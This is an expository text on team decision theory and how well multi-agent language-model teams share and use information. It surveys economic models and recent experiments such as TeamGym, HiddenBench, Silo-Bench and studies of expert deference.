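Airlines faced the same question about seats. In the 1950s, they usually recorded every sale centrally. Beckmann (1958), in *Decision and team problems in airline reservations*, worked out when quotas would be as efficient. With a quota, a booking office can sell up to its limit without consulting anyone, but it may turn passengers away while another office still has seats.

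### Large teams with little exchange

In Groves and Radner's model of enterprises that share a scarce resource, a single exchange, in which managers receive a price and reply with their demands, is nearly as good as full communication when the team is large. Each manager must also make a local decision, such as which production technique to use, and the best technique depends on how much of the resource the enterprise will receive. That amount depends on the other enterprises' demands, which the manager doesn't see.

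The missing information matters less as the team grows. An enterprise's share depends on how its demand compares with the average. If the enterprises' circumstances vary independently, the average of many demands is easy to predict, so each manager can estimate their enterprise's share well without hearing from the others.

This happens quickly in the special case where the total supply is fixed and the resource and the local decision affect each other fairly strongly (*q*² = ½ in Groves and Radner's notation). With *n* enterprises, the single exchange achieves *n*/(*n* + 1) of the value of full communication, which is 67 percent for two enterprises, 91 percent for ten and 99 percent for a hundred. A hundred enterprises need to send only a hundred demands, whereas full communication would require sending 20,000 numbers, two about each enterprise to every manager.

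Groves and Radner assumed quadratic production functions. In *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (1979), Arrow and Radner prove a similar result for a wider class of these functions. They compare a team in which only the resource manager has full information with one in which everyone has it. If the processes' random parameters are independent and have the same distribution, the extra communication adds almost nothing to the average output per process in a large team.

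Even less communication may be enough. *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand*, by Groves and Hart, describes a model in which each firm calculates a demand from its own information. Firms take exactly what they demand until the resource runs out, and the remaining firms get nothing. If the demands are suitably calculated, output per firm still approaches the best attainable level as the number of firms grows.

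These results suit an AI system in which many workers have separate tasks and share a computation budget, so they need little information about one another. The results don't suit the server and the web page that had to agree on a record format, because a mismatch there depends on what one particular partner chooses, and adding more workers doesn't make that choice easier to predict. The results also depend on the tasks' demands being independent. If one unknown factor, such as a badly written specification, makes every task harder at once, the average demand remains uncertain however many workers there are.

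### Too little information and too much

People often misjudge which messages are worth their cost. In MacCrimmon's 1974 study, *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory*, only a tenth of sixty executives recommended the optimal information system for a sugar plantation. Few made any calculations. Most relied on rules of thumb, which were inefficient and sometimes contradicted one another.

Some of their systems collected or passed on too little information. For example, a manager might never receive a report that their decision depended on. Other systems collected too much, including information that nobody used or that improved decisions by less than it cost. In other cases, using the information lowered expected profit even before subtracting its cost, because of how the decisions depended on one another. Similarly, the two workers' loss at *k* = 3 rose as their sensors improved, because each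 followed its own requirement and ignored the other's choice.

### Words for common problems

A team can also reduce the cost of messages by choosing its vocabulary well. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, conclude that the best technical language for an organization has precise words for frequent events and vague words for unusual ones.

In their 2006 working version, a salesman hears a client's problem and describes it to an engineer in one word. Each can learn only a limited number of words, so some words cover several problems. The engineer then searches among the problems that the word covers, so a broader word means a longer search. Suppose there are three possible problems and only two words, and that searching through *n* problems takes *n* units of time. If one problem makes up 80 percent of cases and the others 10 percent each, the common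 problem should have its own word and the other two should share one. The average search then takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 units of time.

Suppose a second unit of the firm has the same three problems, but a different one makes up 80 percent of its cases. With its own code, its average search cost is also 1.2. If the two units are equally busy and have to share a code, the two common problems each make up 45 percent of all cases, and only one of them can have its own word. The average search cost rises to 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 2 = 1.55. If each unit of search costs 40 percent of the revenue from a client, the firm keeps 52 percent of its revenue with separate codes and 38 percent with a shared one. Sharing is worthwhile only if it lets the units serve at least 37 percent more clients, for example by passing clients to whichever engineer is free.

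A firm can also keep separate codes and employ a manager who translates between the units. If the translator is not too expensive, Crémer and colleagues find that a shared code is best when vague words do little harm, a translator when they do more, and complete separation when they do the most. If one engineer has to understand two salesmen and can learn no more words than either of them, both salesmen should use the same code. Crémer and colleagues call this result too strong, since in practice an engineer could learn some extra words for each salesman.

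Incompatible codes can be deadly. The working version describes how US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in April 1994, killing everyone on board. Among other misunderstandings, the Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" while Army pilots did not, so the Air Force pilots did not expect American helicopters in the zone, and the helicopter pilots did not think they were breaking the rules by being there.

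The assumption that members can learn only so many words fits language models less well, since they have already learned the vocabulary of most professions. A team's private abbreviations would still need explaining in every member's prompt, so the size of the context window limits how many the team can use. Two models can also use the same word or notation in different senses, as the pilots did.

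### Designing two-bit messages together

Whether the senders' codes complement each other matters a great deal when messages are very short. Salahshour (2026) tested this with small classifiers in *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence*. In one dataset, one classifier saw the top half of a handwritten digit and another saw the bottom half. Each predicted the digit and sent a two-bit message to a receiver, which had to name the digit from the two messages alone.

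Two bits allow only four messages, so each sender has to group the ten digits. If both senders use the same four groups, the receiver can distinguish at most four classes of digit, however accurate the senders are. If they group the digits differently, there can be up to 16 pairs of messages, which is enough to give each digit its own pair. In one case, when both senders identified the digit correctly, codes designed separately produced only seven distinct pairs, while codes designed together produced ten.

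Salahshour designed each separate code as though its sender were the receiver's only source of information. A program found the joint codes by changing the message for one predicted digit at a time and keeping changes that helped the receiver, which read both messages. It repeated the search from several starting points, including random ones, to reduce the risk of getting stuck as the two components did on their old record format.

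Salahshour also tried a fixed convention that arranges the ten digits in rows of four. One sender reports the row of its predicted digit, and the other reports the column. The senders' codes need no training, and only the receiver learns from examples what each pair of messages usually means.

| Data | Gain from designing codes together | Share of the gain from the fixed convention |
|---|---|---|
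| Optical digits (top and bottom halves) | 22.7 points | 54% |
| Pen digits (horizontal and vertical pen movements) | 18.1 points | 44% |
| Multiple-features digits (two numerical descriptions) | 22.4 points | 63% |

The gain from coordination was positive in all 24 combinations of data, classifiers and training split. It nearly disappeared with three-bit messages, because with eight messages per sender, even separately designed codes distinguished nine or ten digits. When *K* < *C* ≤ *K*ⁿ, *n* accurate senders with *K* messages each can distinguish all *C* classes if they group the classes so that each one produces a different combination of messages, but not if they all use the same groups. Salahshour used this count of possible messages to predict that the gain would peak at the smallest team in this range, before testing it in two further studies, one with digits and one with body-worn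 sensors. The prediction was correct in both.

### Two senders or one

A second sender uses bits that the first could have used, so Salahshour also gave the whole budget to the better sender and none to the other. With four bits, a single sender can name any of the ten digits. Two senders with two bits each cannot send more distinct messages between them, so the second sender helps only if it has evidence that the first lacks. Ao and colleagues' theorem does not determine which arrangement does better, because the single sender sees only its own part of the evidence.

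The results were mixed. On optical digits, the team beat the single sender when it had four or more bits. On pen digits, splitting four bits equally did worse than the single sender, but giving three bits to the stronger sender and one to the weaker gained 0.9 points. On multiple-features digits, the best division usually gave the weaker sender no bits. The clearest success was on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where two senders with six bits in total raised accuracy by 2.7 points and removed about half of the single sender's errors.

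On other data, large gains from coordination did not make the team worthwhile. Salahshour split encyclopedia abstracts into two halves and had a classifier built on a frozen language model read each half. With 219 topics, designing the codes together gained up to 30 points over designing them separately, but the team never beat the single sender by more than 0.6 points at any budget. When both senders reported their full predictions, the receiver scored 75.3 percent, while the single sender scored 87.6 percent. An ideal receiver would have matched the single sender by ignoring the second message. The actual receiver had to learn from examples what each of nearly 48,000 possible topic pairs meant, and had probably seen few examples of most.

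These systems used classifiers with fitted message codes, so the sizes of the gains are weak evidence about agents that write to each other in ordinary language. For those agents too, a better protocol should raise a team's score, but the designer still has to check whether one member with the same budget would do as well.

### Why the value of a partner depends on the pair

Testing senders individually can't always show whether they would make a good team. Salahshour demonstrates this with a question that has two equally likely answers. Two senders see the same cue, which gives the right answer with probability 1 − *ε*, where *ε* is at most ½. Each also sees a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With probability *ρ*, the two private bits match if the cue is right and differ if it is wrong. Otherwise they are independent and reveal nothing.

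The communication budget is two bits. Because a sender's private bit is useless on its own, a single sender can do no better than report the cue, which is right with probability 1 − *ε*.

Two senders can use the exclusive-or, an operation that gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ:

1. Sender 1 sends the exclusive-or of the cue and its private bit.
2. Sender 2 sends its private bit.
3. The receiver takes the exclusive-or of the two messages. The result is the cue itself if the private bits match, and the opposite of the cue if they differ.

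When the private bits are linked, the receiver is always right, because it reverses the cue exactly when the cue is wrong. When they are independent, it is right half the time. Its overall chance of being right is therefore *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/2 = (1 + *ρ*)/2. The gain over a single sender is

(1 + *ρ*)/2 − (1 − *ε*) = ½[*ρ* − (1 − 2*ε*)]

Salahshour proves that no other codes or division of the two bits would give a larger gain. If the formula's result is negative, the team should let one sender report the cue.

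Suppose the cue is right 90 percent of the time. The two senders' exclusive-or code is right 50 percent of the time when *ρ* = 0, 90 percent when *ρ* = 0.8, 95 percent when *ρ* = 0.9 and 100 percent when *ρ* = 1. Yet each sender alone looks the same in all four cases, with a cue that is right 90 percent of the time and a private bit unrelated to the answer. Longer reports of each sender's confidence would not help, because the private bit does not affect that confidence. Chu and Shen's agents lost the information about connectors in the same way.

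A designer can test the senders together on the same examples, but may need many of them. At *ρ* = 0.9, a receiver that learned from 32 examples was already right 94.9 percent of the time. But the team passed a statistical test for being better than the single sender in only 6 percent of trials with 32 examples, and in 90 percent with 512.

Salahshour's other experiments show that teams chosen without paired tests can do worse than a single sender. On the 219-topic texts, a rule relied on separate measurements of the senders and on the assumption that their errors were independent for any given topic. It approved 64 teams with an average predicted gain of 1.7 points, but all 64 did worse than the single sender, by an average of 6.2 points.

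In a test with body-worn sensors, Salahshour measured the senders together on four people, then predicted whether each of six teams would beat a single sensor on four new people. All six predictions had the right sign, but five were losses, and the one predicted gain, of 4.8 points, turned out to be only 0.04. This is some evidence that paired tests can rule out bad teams, but hardly any that they can find good ones. The receivers also got combinations of messages that were absent from their training data. These made up as much as 22 percent of a new person's data.

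### Agreeing on a convention during the task

A designer fixes the codes that Salahshour's senders use, whereas Davidson and colleagues studied language models that had to find a convention themselves. Two agents each received a text map of the same 6 × 6 maze. Each map hid about half of the squares, but together the maps showed all of them. The agents had to agree on every move and had up to 50 turns. The prompts included the rules of the task but no instructions for describing squares or moves.

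For comparison, Davidson and colleagues gave a single agent the full map or both partial maps. Half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze alone with the full map, and about a third of the models did clearly worse with the two partial maps. Almost all of them did worse again when they had to work with a copy of themselves. A score of 1 means the agreed moves reached the goal, and lower scores reflect the distance that remained. These pairs' average scores ranged from 0.90 for Grok 3 mini and 0.88 for OpenAI's o3 to 0.39 for GPT-4.1 mini.

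The channel was large enough for one agent to send its whole map, which has only 36 squares, in the first message and leave the planning to the other. Most of the loss must therefore come from how the models used the channel, as with Sun and colleagues' divided puzzles.

In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 used different coordinate conventions even though they shared the same weights. The first gave the row before the column, without saying so, and the second gave the column first. The start and the goal were at (1, 1) and (5, 5), which mean the same thing in either order, so they did not reveal the mismatch. The agents then disagreed about whether particular squares were walls.

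The opening message strongly affected the score. When o3 opened a conversation with another copy of itself, it typically stated that rows and columns were numbered from zero at the top left, listed every square it could see, and asked about the squares it needed. GPT-4.1 mini's opening message described the squares next to the start in words such as "right" and "down". When the two models worked together, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. In one example where GPT-4.1 mini began, o3 partly copied its style and planned only a step or two ahead.

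In another experiment, o3 wrote only the first message, and then a copy of GPT-4.1 mini replaced it. That one message substantially improved the weaker model's results. o3 had seen only half of the maze, so it could not have supplied the solution. It mainly contributed a coordinate system that the other agents could follow, much like the row-and-column convention for digits. When two weak models began and o3 joined later, o3 helped less the longer they had been talking.

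All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger ones generally lost less, so the gap may be smaller for current models. A designer who controls both agents can also avoid much of the problem by specifying the coordinate system in their standing prompts. Davidson and colleagues are more concerned with agents that different organizations build independently. Common standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol specify how these agents connect to tools and to one another's systems, but nobody can write a convention in advance for every task the agents might share. When a task has no convention, the agents have to use some of their first messages to establish one.

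## Whether AI teams find, share and use what their members know

Even with a good convention for messages, a team can fail to use a fact that one of its members had from the start. The member has to notice that the fact matters and report it, and whoever decides has to give it the right weight. Language models can fail at each of these three steps, which team theory treats as automatic, and several recent experiments show where they fail.

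### Finding the facts that a decision needs

To follow a fact through a team, a researcher first has to know which facts the decision depends on. Park and colleagues worked this out for the problems in TeamGym, which come from contracts, regulations, tax cases, company filings, medical records, biomedical papers and software. They call a set of facts *S* sufficient if the same decision is best in every possible case that fits those facts. In symbols, some decision belongs to *D*\*(*q*) for every *q* in Ω(*S*), where Ω(*S*) is the set of cases that fit *S* and *D*\*(*q*) is the set of best decisions in case *q*. The facts are pivotal if they are sufficient together but not when any one of them is missing.

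One problem is to find how many digital customers CVS Health had in 2022 per billion dollars of revenue in each of three business segments, and which segment had the highest ratio. The pivotal facts are the number of customers and the three revenues, and in the team version each of four members holds one of these figures.

Nobody could list every possible case, so Park and colleagues approximate the definition. They first find the passages used in the reasoning behind a reference answer. Where the reasoning does not show whether a passage is necessary, a model checks whether the answer becomes uncertain without it. GPT-5.4 later rechecked 40 problems from two of the sources and agreed in 129 of 134 cases that removing a fact left the answer unsupported. The test is looser for code repair, since many different patches can fix the same fault.

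The main experiment uses 341 problems and three conditions:

- One model receives all the pivotal facts and decides.
- Each member of a team receives one pivotal fact. A coordinator, which runs on the same model, questions the members one at a time and then decides.
- The team works in the same way, but each member receives source documents that contain its fact instead of the fact alone.

Averaged over eight models and 12 sources, success fell from 63.4 percent in the first condition to 40.5 percent in the second and 20.6 percent in the third. Dividing the facts lowered success by 22.9 percentage points, and having to find them in documents lowered it by a further 19.9.

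Team theory's imitation argument predicts the direction of the first loss but not its size. A pivotal fact in the legal problems averages about 100 tokens, so ideal members could quote their facts and lose nothing. The second loss goes against the theory, because the documents include the pivotal facts, and ideal members would do at least as well with the documents as with the facts alone.

Much of the second loss has little to do with teamwork. On questions about biomedical papers, GPT-5.5 working alone succeeded 93.3 percent of the time when given the pivotal facts but only 31.1 percent when given the papers' text. That text averaged under 6,000 tokens, so length alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The model probably failed to pick out the findings needed for a complete answer. With contracts, the same change lowered its success rate only from 96.7 to 86.7 percent.

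### A stronger model loses less on some tasks

Results differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. The table compares GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the experiment, with the average of all eight. The other seven were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3. In every column, the models received the pivotal facts directly.

| Type of problem | Average, one model | Average, team | GPT-5.5, one model | GPT-5.5, team |
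|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings (FinDVer) | 59.2% | 25.4% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Tax calculations | 63.6% | 37.2% | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Contracts | 90.4% | 72.5% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Biomedical papers | 49.4% | 30.8% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Medical records | 79.3% | 44.8% | 96.6% | 65.5% |
| Questions about code | 49.2% | 34.8% | 84.4% | 43.8% |
| Code repair | 9.0% | 2.4% | 72.2% | 19.4% |

On the first four kinds of problem, GPT-5.5 lost less than five points when a team divided the facts. Developers have since released stronger models, so the average loss of 22.9 points is probably a poor guide to current systems on such tasks. The losses on software were much larger, at 41 and 53 points. Code repair had only 12 problems, and each member's evidence averaged about 3,600 tokens, which is hard to pass on in a message. But the facts needed for questions about code averaged only 130 tokens, so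 their length does not explain the loss on those questions.

Two features of the experiment probably make the first loss look larger than it is. Park and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the pivotal facts, which favours the single model when GPT-5.5 is tested. In the legal problems, 276 team runs also stopped early because a member's reply did not follow the required format, and 250 of those replies came from the two Claude models. The loss from dividing the facts was 25.5 points across all the legal runs, but 20.5 across those that produced a valid decision.

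### Hidden profiles

In 1985, the psychologists Stasser and Titus studied how human groups pool information that only some members have. Their work led to a kind of experiment called the hidden profile. The experimenters give every member a common set of facts, which favours a wrong option. They also give each member facts that the others lack, and only the combined facts point to the right option. They don't tell the members that their information differs.

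*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes a task in which four members must choose where to evacuate. The facts they all share make a town beyond a tunnel and a city across a bridge look better than a hill with a poorly equipped school. One member also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts make the hill the right choice.

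A member who knows only the river's level has little reason to think it matters, because the bridge is still passable. The level becomes decisive only when combined with the news about the dam. A member may therefore be unable to tell on its own which facts matter, however well it reasons. If messages use no resources, the best rule is to report everything.

Li and colleagues gave three such tasks to groups of people and to groups of GPT-4.1 agents. Before discussion, people chose correctly 12.5 percent of the time and agents 0.8 percent. After discussion, people chose correctly 38.5 percent of the time and agents 23.3 percent. People who had all the facts from the start were right 60.4 percent of the time, and agents who had them were right 73.3 percent of the time.

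Their benchmark, HiddenBench, contains these three tasks, along with five from earlier research on human groups and 57 that GPT-4.1 generated. Li and colleagues chose the 57 from 200 candidates, keeping those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts but rarely with one member's share. They then tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, all of which now have stronger successors. Groups were right 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while single models with all the facts were right 80.7 percent of the time. The best group, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 percent, 31 points below the model's score with all the facts. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap, at 75 points.

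As in TeamGym, the theory predicts that groups will not beat a fully informed model, but it does not explain why the gap is so large.

### Facts that members do not report

Li and colleagues tested whether agents were failing to report facts or failing to use them. On 18 tasks, they made each agent's first message include all its facts. Accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The theory predicts this recovery and its approximate size, because full disclosure gives the group the same evidence as the single model. The starting scores are surprisingly low, given that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0 percent on the whole benchmark after ordinary discussion. This makes the exact gain uncertain, but the models could clearly use the facts once they saw them.

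Asking agents to share what they knew worked less well than forcing them to. On the original three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 36.7 percent when the prompt explained that members had different information, and 46.7 percent when it told them to share everything. A short procedure did better on the 18 tasks. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarized the evidence and voted. All three models tested scored between 72.7 and 80.0 percent with this procedure, although it didn't require agents to share everything.

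Longer discussion and extra dissent helped less reliably. GPT-4.1's accuracy peaked at 15 rounds of discussion and was lower at 20. Telling one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the others raised accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 percent, but the same change lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9 to 30.6 percent. These tests used only three tasks.

### Questions that are too narrow

A coordinator can draw out missing facts by asking for them, but its questions can also discourage members from reporting anything else. Park and colleagues found this when they compared five communication structures:

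- members speak in a fixed order
- each speaker chooses the next one
- all members respond at once
- a coordinator questions one member at a time
- a coordinator puts the same question to everyone

In the first three, a separate model reads the messages and decides. In the last two, the coordinator decides.

The best structure depended on who held which facts. In the legal problems, letting each speaker choose the next one beat simultaneous responses by 3.9 points when everyone knew one of the pivotal facts. It did 9.8 points worse than simultaneous responses when the team instead had an extra member with no pivotal fact. Team theory allows for such a dependence in general, but ideal members who could quote their facts would do equally well in all these structures. The differences therefore come from how actual models use the structures, and the theory does not show which structure will work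 best.

In one set of 59 finance problems, two Qwen3 models did better when they spoke in a fixed order than when they answered a coordinator. The advantage was 17.8 points when each member held one pivotal fact, and 31.4 points when one member held all but one of the pivotal facts. With the coordinator, members with pivotal facts still spoke in 99.2 percent of cases. But the coordinator often asked about only one of the topics a member knew about, and the member answered only that question.

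To test this explanation, Park and colleagues replayed the conversations with the same speakers in the same order, but changed what the coordinator said to them. In some versions, they added a list of the topics the member had evidence on and an instruction to report on each.

| Coordinator's message | One pivotal fact each | One member holds all but one |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 65.5% | 37.3% |
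| Original question and list of topics | 69.2% | 50.6% |
| "It is your turn to contribute" | 71.5% | 64.1% |
| "It is your turn to contribute" and list of topics | 74.3% | 70.9% |

In one case, the coordinator asked how a company recorded its fees from financial restructuring. The member also had evidence about an acquisition, the company's tax rate and its spending on pay. The member reported two of its five facts, and the team failed in all three attempts. With the list of topics, the member reported all five, and the team succeeded every time.

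Ideal members would report whatever was useful whether they received a specific question or a generic invitation, so replacing one with the other could not help them. The models seem to have treated the specific question as a limit on what to say. A designer can address this by telling members in their standing prompts to add relevant facts even when nobody asks for them.

The coordinator also needs to know whom to ask. Team theory assumes that members know the information structure but not one another's observations. In TeamGym, short public descriptions show what each member is likely to know about. For 29 problems about court cases, Park and colleagues shuffled these descriptions among the members without changing which facts each member held. With Qwen3-235B, every pivotal fact came up in the conversation in all 29 problems under the correct descriptions, but in only 18 under the shuffled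 ones. The average answer score fell from 77.6 to 46.9 percent.

### Messages that are too short

Even a willing member cannot report a fact in full if the message limit is too short. Park and colleagues varied the token limit on each message for GPT-5.5 teams that used documents to work on 53 contract and court-case problems. The average success rate rose from 55.3 percent with a limit of 32 tokens to 78.6 percent with 128, and did not improve further with 256.

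Nearly all the gain from longer messages came from the court cases, where success rose from about 38 to 79 percent. For contracts, it rose only from 76 percent with the shortest messages to 78 percent. The contract problems are multiple choice and mostly depend on two facts, while the court cases require a written answer based on eight to twelve facts. A pivotal fact in a court case averages 69 tokens, so a 32-token message will often cut it off, while a 128-token message usually has enough room.

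The theory predicts that raising the message limit helps an ideal team until the messages can carry everything useful. Given the length of the facts, we can estimate roughly where the gain should stop, but not how large it should be. Qwen3-32B did not improve consistently with longer messages. It solved at most 7 percent of the court cases at any limit, so message length was not its main problem.

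### Irrelevant messages

The model that makes the final decision can still be misled by other messages after members have reported the right facts. Park and colleagues studied this with 44 tax problems and three models, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.5. Two members held all the pivotal facts and the others held none. All members responded at the same time, and a separate model made the final decision.

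The team succeeded 69.7 percent of the time when the other members had no documents. When the other members received case facts and tax law, success fell to 22.5 percent, even though the two informed members had the same facts as before. The other members wrote about 1,400 tokens in total instead of 370, while the informed members wrote about 200 in both cases.

Park and colleagues then kept all the messages fixed and repeated only the final decision. The teams succeeded 21.2 percent of the time with the full conversation and 68.9 percent of the time without the messages from members who had no pivotal facts. Removing these messages substantially helped GPT-5.5 as well as weaker models. It made almost no difference when those members had received no documents.

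Extra messages cannot hurt an ideal decision maker, so the theory predicts neither the harm nor its size. The experiment does not separate the effects of length, distraction and contradictory advice. A designer also couldn't apply the same remedy directly, because it depended on Park and colleagues knowing in advance which members held the pivotal facts.

Members' comments on one another's facts can help as well as harm. In 79 problems, Park and colleagues started with the pivotal facts that members had reported correctly and added members' correct inferences, leaving out any direct statement of the answer. Adding the inferences raised success by 14.6 and 17.7 points when a Qwen3 model decided, but only by 5.7 and 8.2 when GPT-5.5 did. Most of these inferences combined facts that the deciding model already had, so an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from them, and the stronger model could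 draw more of them itself.

The best communication structure depended on which model made the final decision. When Qwen3 decided, teams did better if members could read and build on earlier messages, but when GPT-5.5 decided, teams did best if members responded simultaneously. Reading earlier messages also let members repeat one another's mistakes. Removing the sentences that built on an earlier error raised success by 5.7 to 7.6 points in teams of Qwen3-235B members, but had no clear effect in teams of the smaller Qwen3 model.

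### Computing with divided data

A team may have to share its members' data and also calculate something from it. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 programming-style tasks and teams of 2 to 100 agents. Each agent received an equal share of the data and could communicate through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. Every agent then had to submit an answer.

The easiest tasks, such as finding a maximum, need only one agent to collect a result from each of the others and announce the answer. In tasks of medium difficulty, such as computing running totals, each agent depends mainly on its neighbours. The hardest tasks, such as sorting all the data, may require information from every agent. Across 1,620 runs, an average of 36.9 percent of agents gave the right answer with DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9 percent with GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2 percent with Qwen3-Next-80B.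 These were open-weight models from 2025, and the experiment included no closed models.

For comparison, a single agent received all the data. The total amount of data grew with the number of agents, so the single agent's task became harder too. Each cell in the table gives the single agent's score, then the team's, for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Agents in the team | Collecting results | Working with neighbours | Combining everything |
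|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% / 82.0% | 90.0% / 62.0% | 80.0% / 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% / 51.3% | 73.3% / 22.0% | 60.0% / 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% / 18.0% | 30.0% / 6.0% | 26.7% / 0% |

The single agent did better in every comparison, as the theory predicts for ideal decision makers, but the theory does not explain how fast the teams' performance declined. The agents often organized themselves sensibly. When finding a maximum, for example, most of them sent their results to one agent without being told to. In the hardest tasks, however, teams with a central agent succeeded less often because that agent had too much data to process.

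Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather enough information but fail to combine it. Their classification of failures only partly supports this. The most common problem was answering too early, which an agent did in 37.2 percent of the runs they classified. One agent submitted its answer after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. In 29.9 percent of runs the agents did not agree on an answer, and in 28.6 percent an agent received all the data but miscalculated. A run could have more than one of these problems.

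Their other evidence is that DeepSeek-V3.1 had a partial score of 88.0 percent on the easiest tasks, where only 62.0 percent of its answers were exactly right. But the partial score for these tasks counts answers that are close to correct, and an agent can come close without having all the data. The results show that agents are poor at judging when they know enough at least as clearly as they show that agents have trouble combining data.

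### Teams that do not follow their expert

When one member knows much more than the others, an ideal team would do at least as well as that member, because it could adopt that member's answer. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that teams of language models often did worse than their best member.

In one task, four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. One agent also received the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. After four rounds of discussion, the team's error was 79 percent larger than this expert's. Telling the team who the expert was did not help, and the error was then 82 percent larger. Results were similar for a task about survival at sea. In a third task, a hidden profile about a student election, naming the expert reduced the excess error from 99 to 74 percent. According to earlier research that Pappu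 and colleagues cite, human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. The models in these tasks were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both now very old.

Teams did worse when non-experts proposed compromises and better when non-experts deferred to the expert. This correlation was significant in the moon and election tasks but not in the sea task. Larger teams also did worse relative to the expert. Both findings fit a rule that gives every member equal weight. If all the other members give the same number, averaging it with the expert's moves the team's answer away from the expert's number and toward theirs by half the distance in a team of two, three quarters in a team of four, and seven eighths in a team of eight. Averaging also limits the influence of a bad member, and teams did only slightly worse when one member was instructed to sabotage the ranking.

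The evidence is weaker for more capable models. Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams, with members ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. In one condition, they told the team which member was best suited to each question, which they determined using the correct answers.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team without this information | Team with this information | Perfect choice among members |
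|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their experts by 6.3 to 41.1 percent, but this compares the teams in the second column of scores with a perfect choice among members on every question. Even an ideal team may not be able to choose that well, because its members don't know in advance who is right. Compared with the best single model, the same teams were one or two points worse on three benchmarks and half a point worse on another, which could easily be chance. The only large loss was 10.5 points on MATH-500.

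Teams that were told which member to trust beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, but they did not make full use of this information. Always adopting the named member's answer would have given them the score of a perfect choice among members. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, they fell 11.5 points short of that score.

### Training members to work together

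Park and colleagues also used TeamGym to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, with reinforcement learning. The training rewarded only the quality of the final decision, as judged by GPT-5.5, so any improvement in how members communicated was a by-product of training for better decisions.

In one experiment, a coordinator and its members were trained together on contract problems. The average score on 36 validation problems rose from 12.0 to 22.4 percent. The coordinator learned to question every member on every problem, up from 81 percent of problems before training, and kept its questions short. It also questioned every member on 26 problems about merger agreements, which were not part of the training, but the score on those rose only from 5.1 to 5.6 percent.

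Park and colleagues also trained the members first and the coordinator afterwards, which raised the validation score from 12.1 to 23.3 percent. Improving one rule at a time did about as well as improving both together, but it led the coordinator to ask much longer questions and to contact every member in only two thirds of the problems. Neither method's gains carried over to merger agreements. Park and colleagues ran each method once and used the same validation problems to choose which version of the model to keep and to score it, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the risk of getting stuck when improving one rule at a time.

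The other experiment had no coordinator. Each speaker either chose the next speaker or ended the discussion and gave the answer. The score on 40 new problems with four members rose from 33.5 to 41.1 percent after training on questions about company filings and annual reports, although the annual-report problems used in training had only two or three members. The share of new problems in which every member spoke rose from 62.5 to 82.5 percent.

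To find the source of the improvement, Park and colleagues combined conversations from before and after training with final decisions by each version of the model. On 40 validation problems, the trained conversations raised the score by about 7 points whichever version made the decision. Replacing only the deciding model made no clear difference, so the gain came from better conversations. More participation clearly brought out more pivotal facts on the filings used for validation, but on the new annual-report problems the change in pivotal facts was within the range of chance. This experiment also used a single training run.

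## When one member's action changes what another sees

In the hidden-profile experiments, members could affect what others knew only by sending messages. Many AI agents also work on things that other agents have changed, such as a file, a database or a set of tests. An agent that edits a file changes what the next agent sees when it opens that file, even if the two never exchange a message.

### Static and dynamic teams

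Arrow's managers formed a static team, in which member 2 observes *y*₂ = *η*₂(*s*). In a dynamic team, what member 2 observes can also depend on member 1's earlier action, so *y*₂ = *η*₂(*s*, *d*₁). Ho and Chu, in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, call member 1 a precedent of member 2 if member 1's action can affect what member 2 observes, either directly or through other members' actions. Timing alone does not make a team dynamic, so two agents that work a day apart are still a static team if neither can affect what the other reads.

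Dynamic teams are harder to analyse because changing an early rule also changes later observations. Suppose member 2 measures a quantity that member 1 has just adjusted. If member 1 adjusts it in a complicated way, member 2's reading may not have a normal distribution even if the original quantity did. Radner's theorem covers only static teams, so person-by-person optimal rules may not be the best.

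### Knowing what the earlier member knew

Ho and Chu found a large class of dynamic teams that avoid these problems. They call an information structure partially nested if, whenever one member's action can affect what another sees, the second member knows everything the first knew when it acted.

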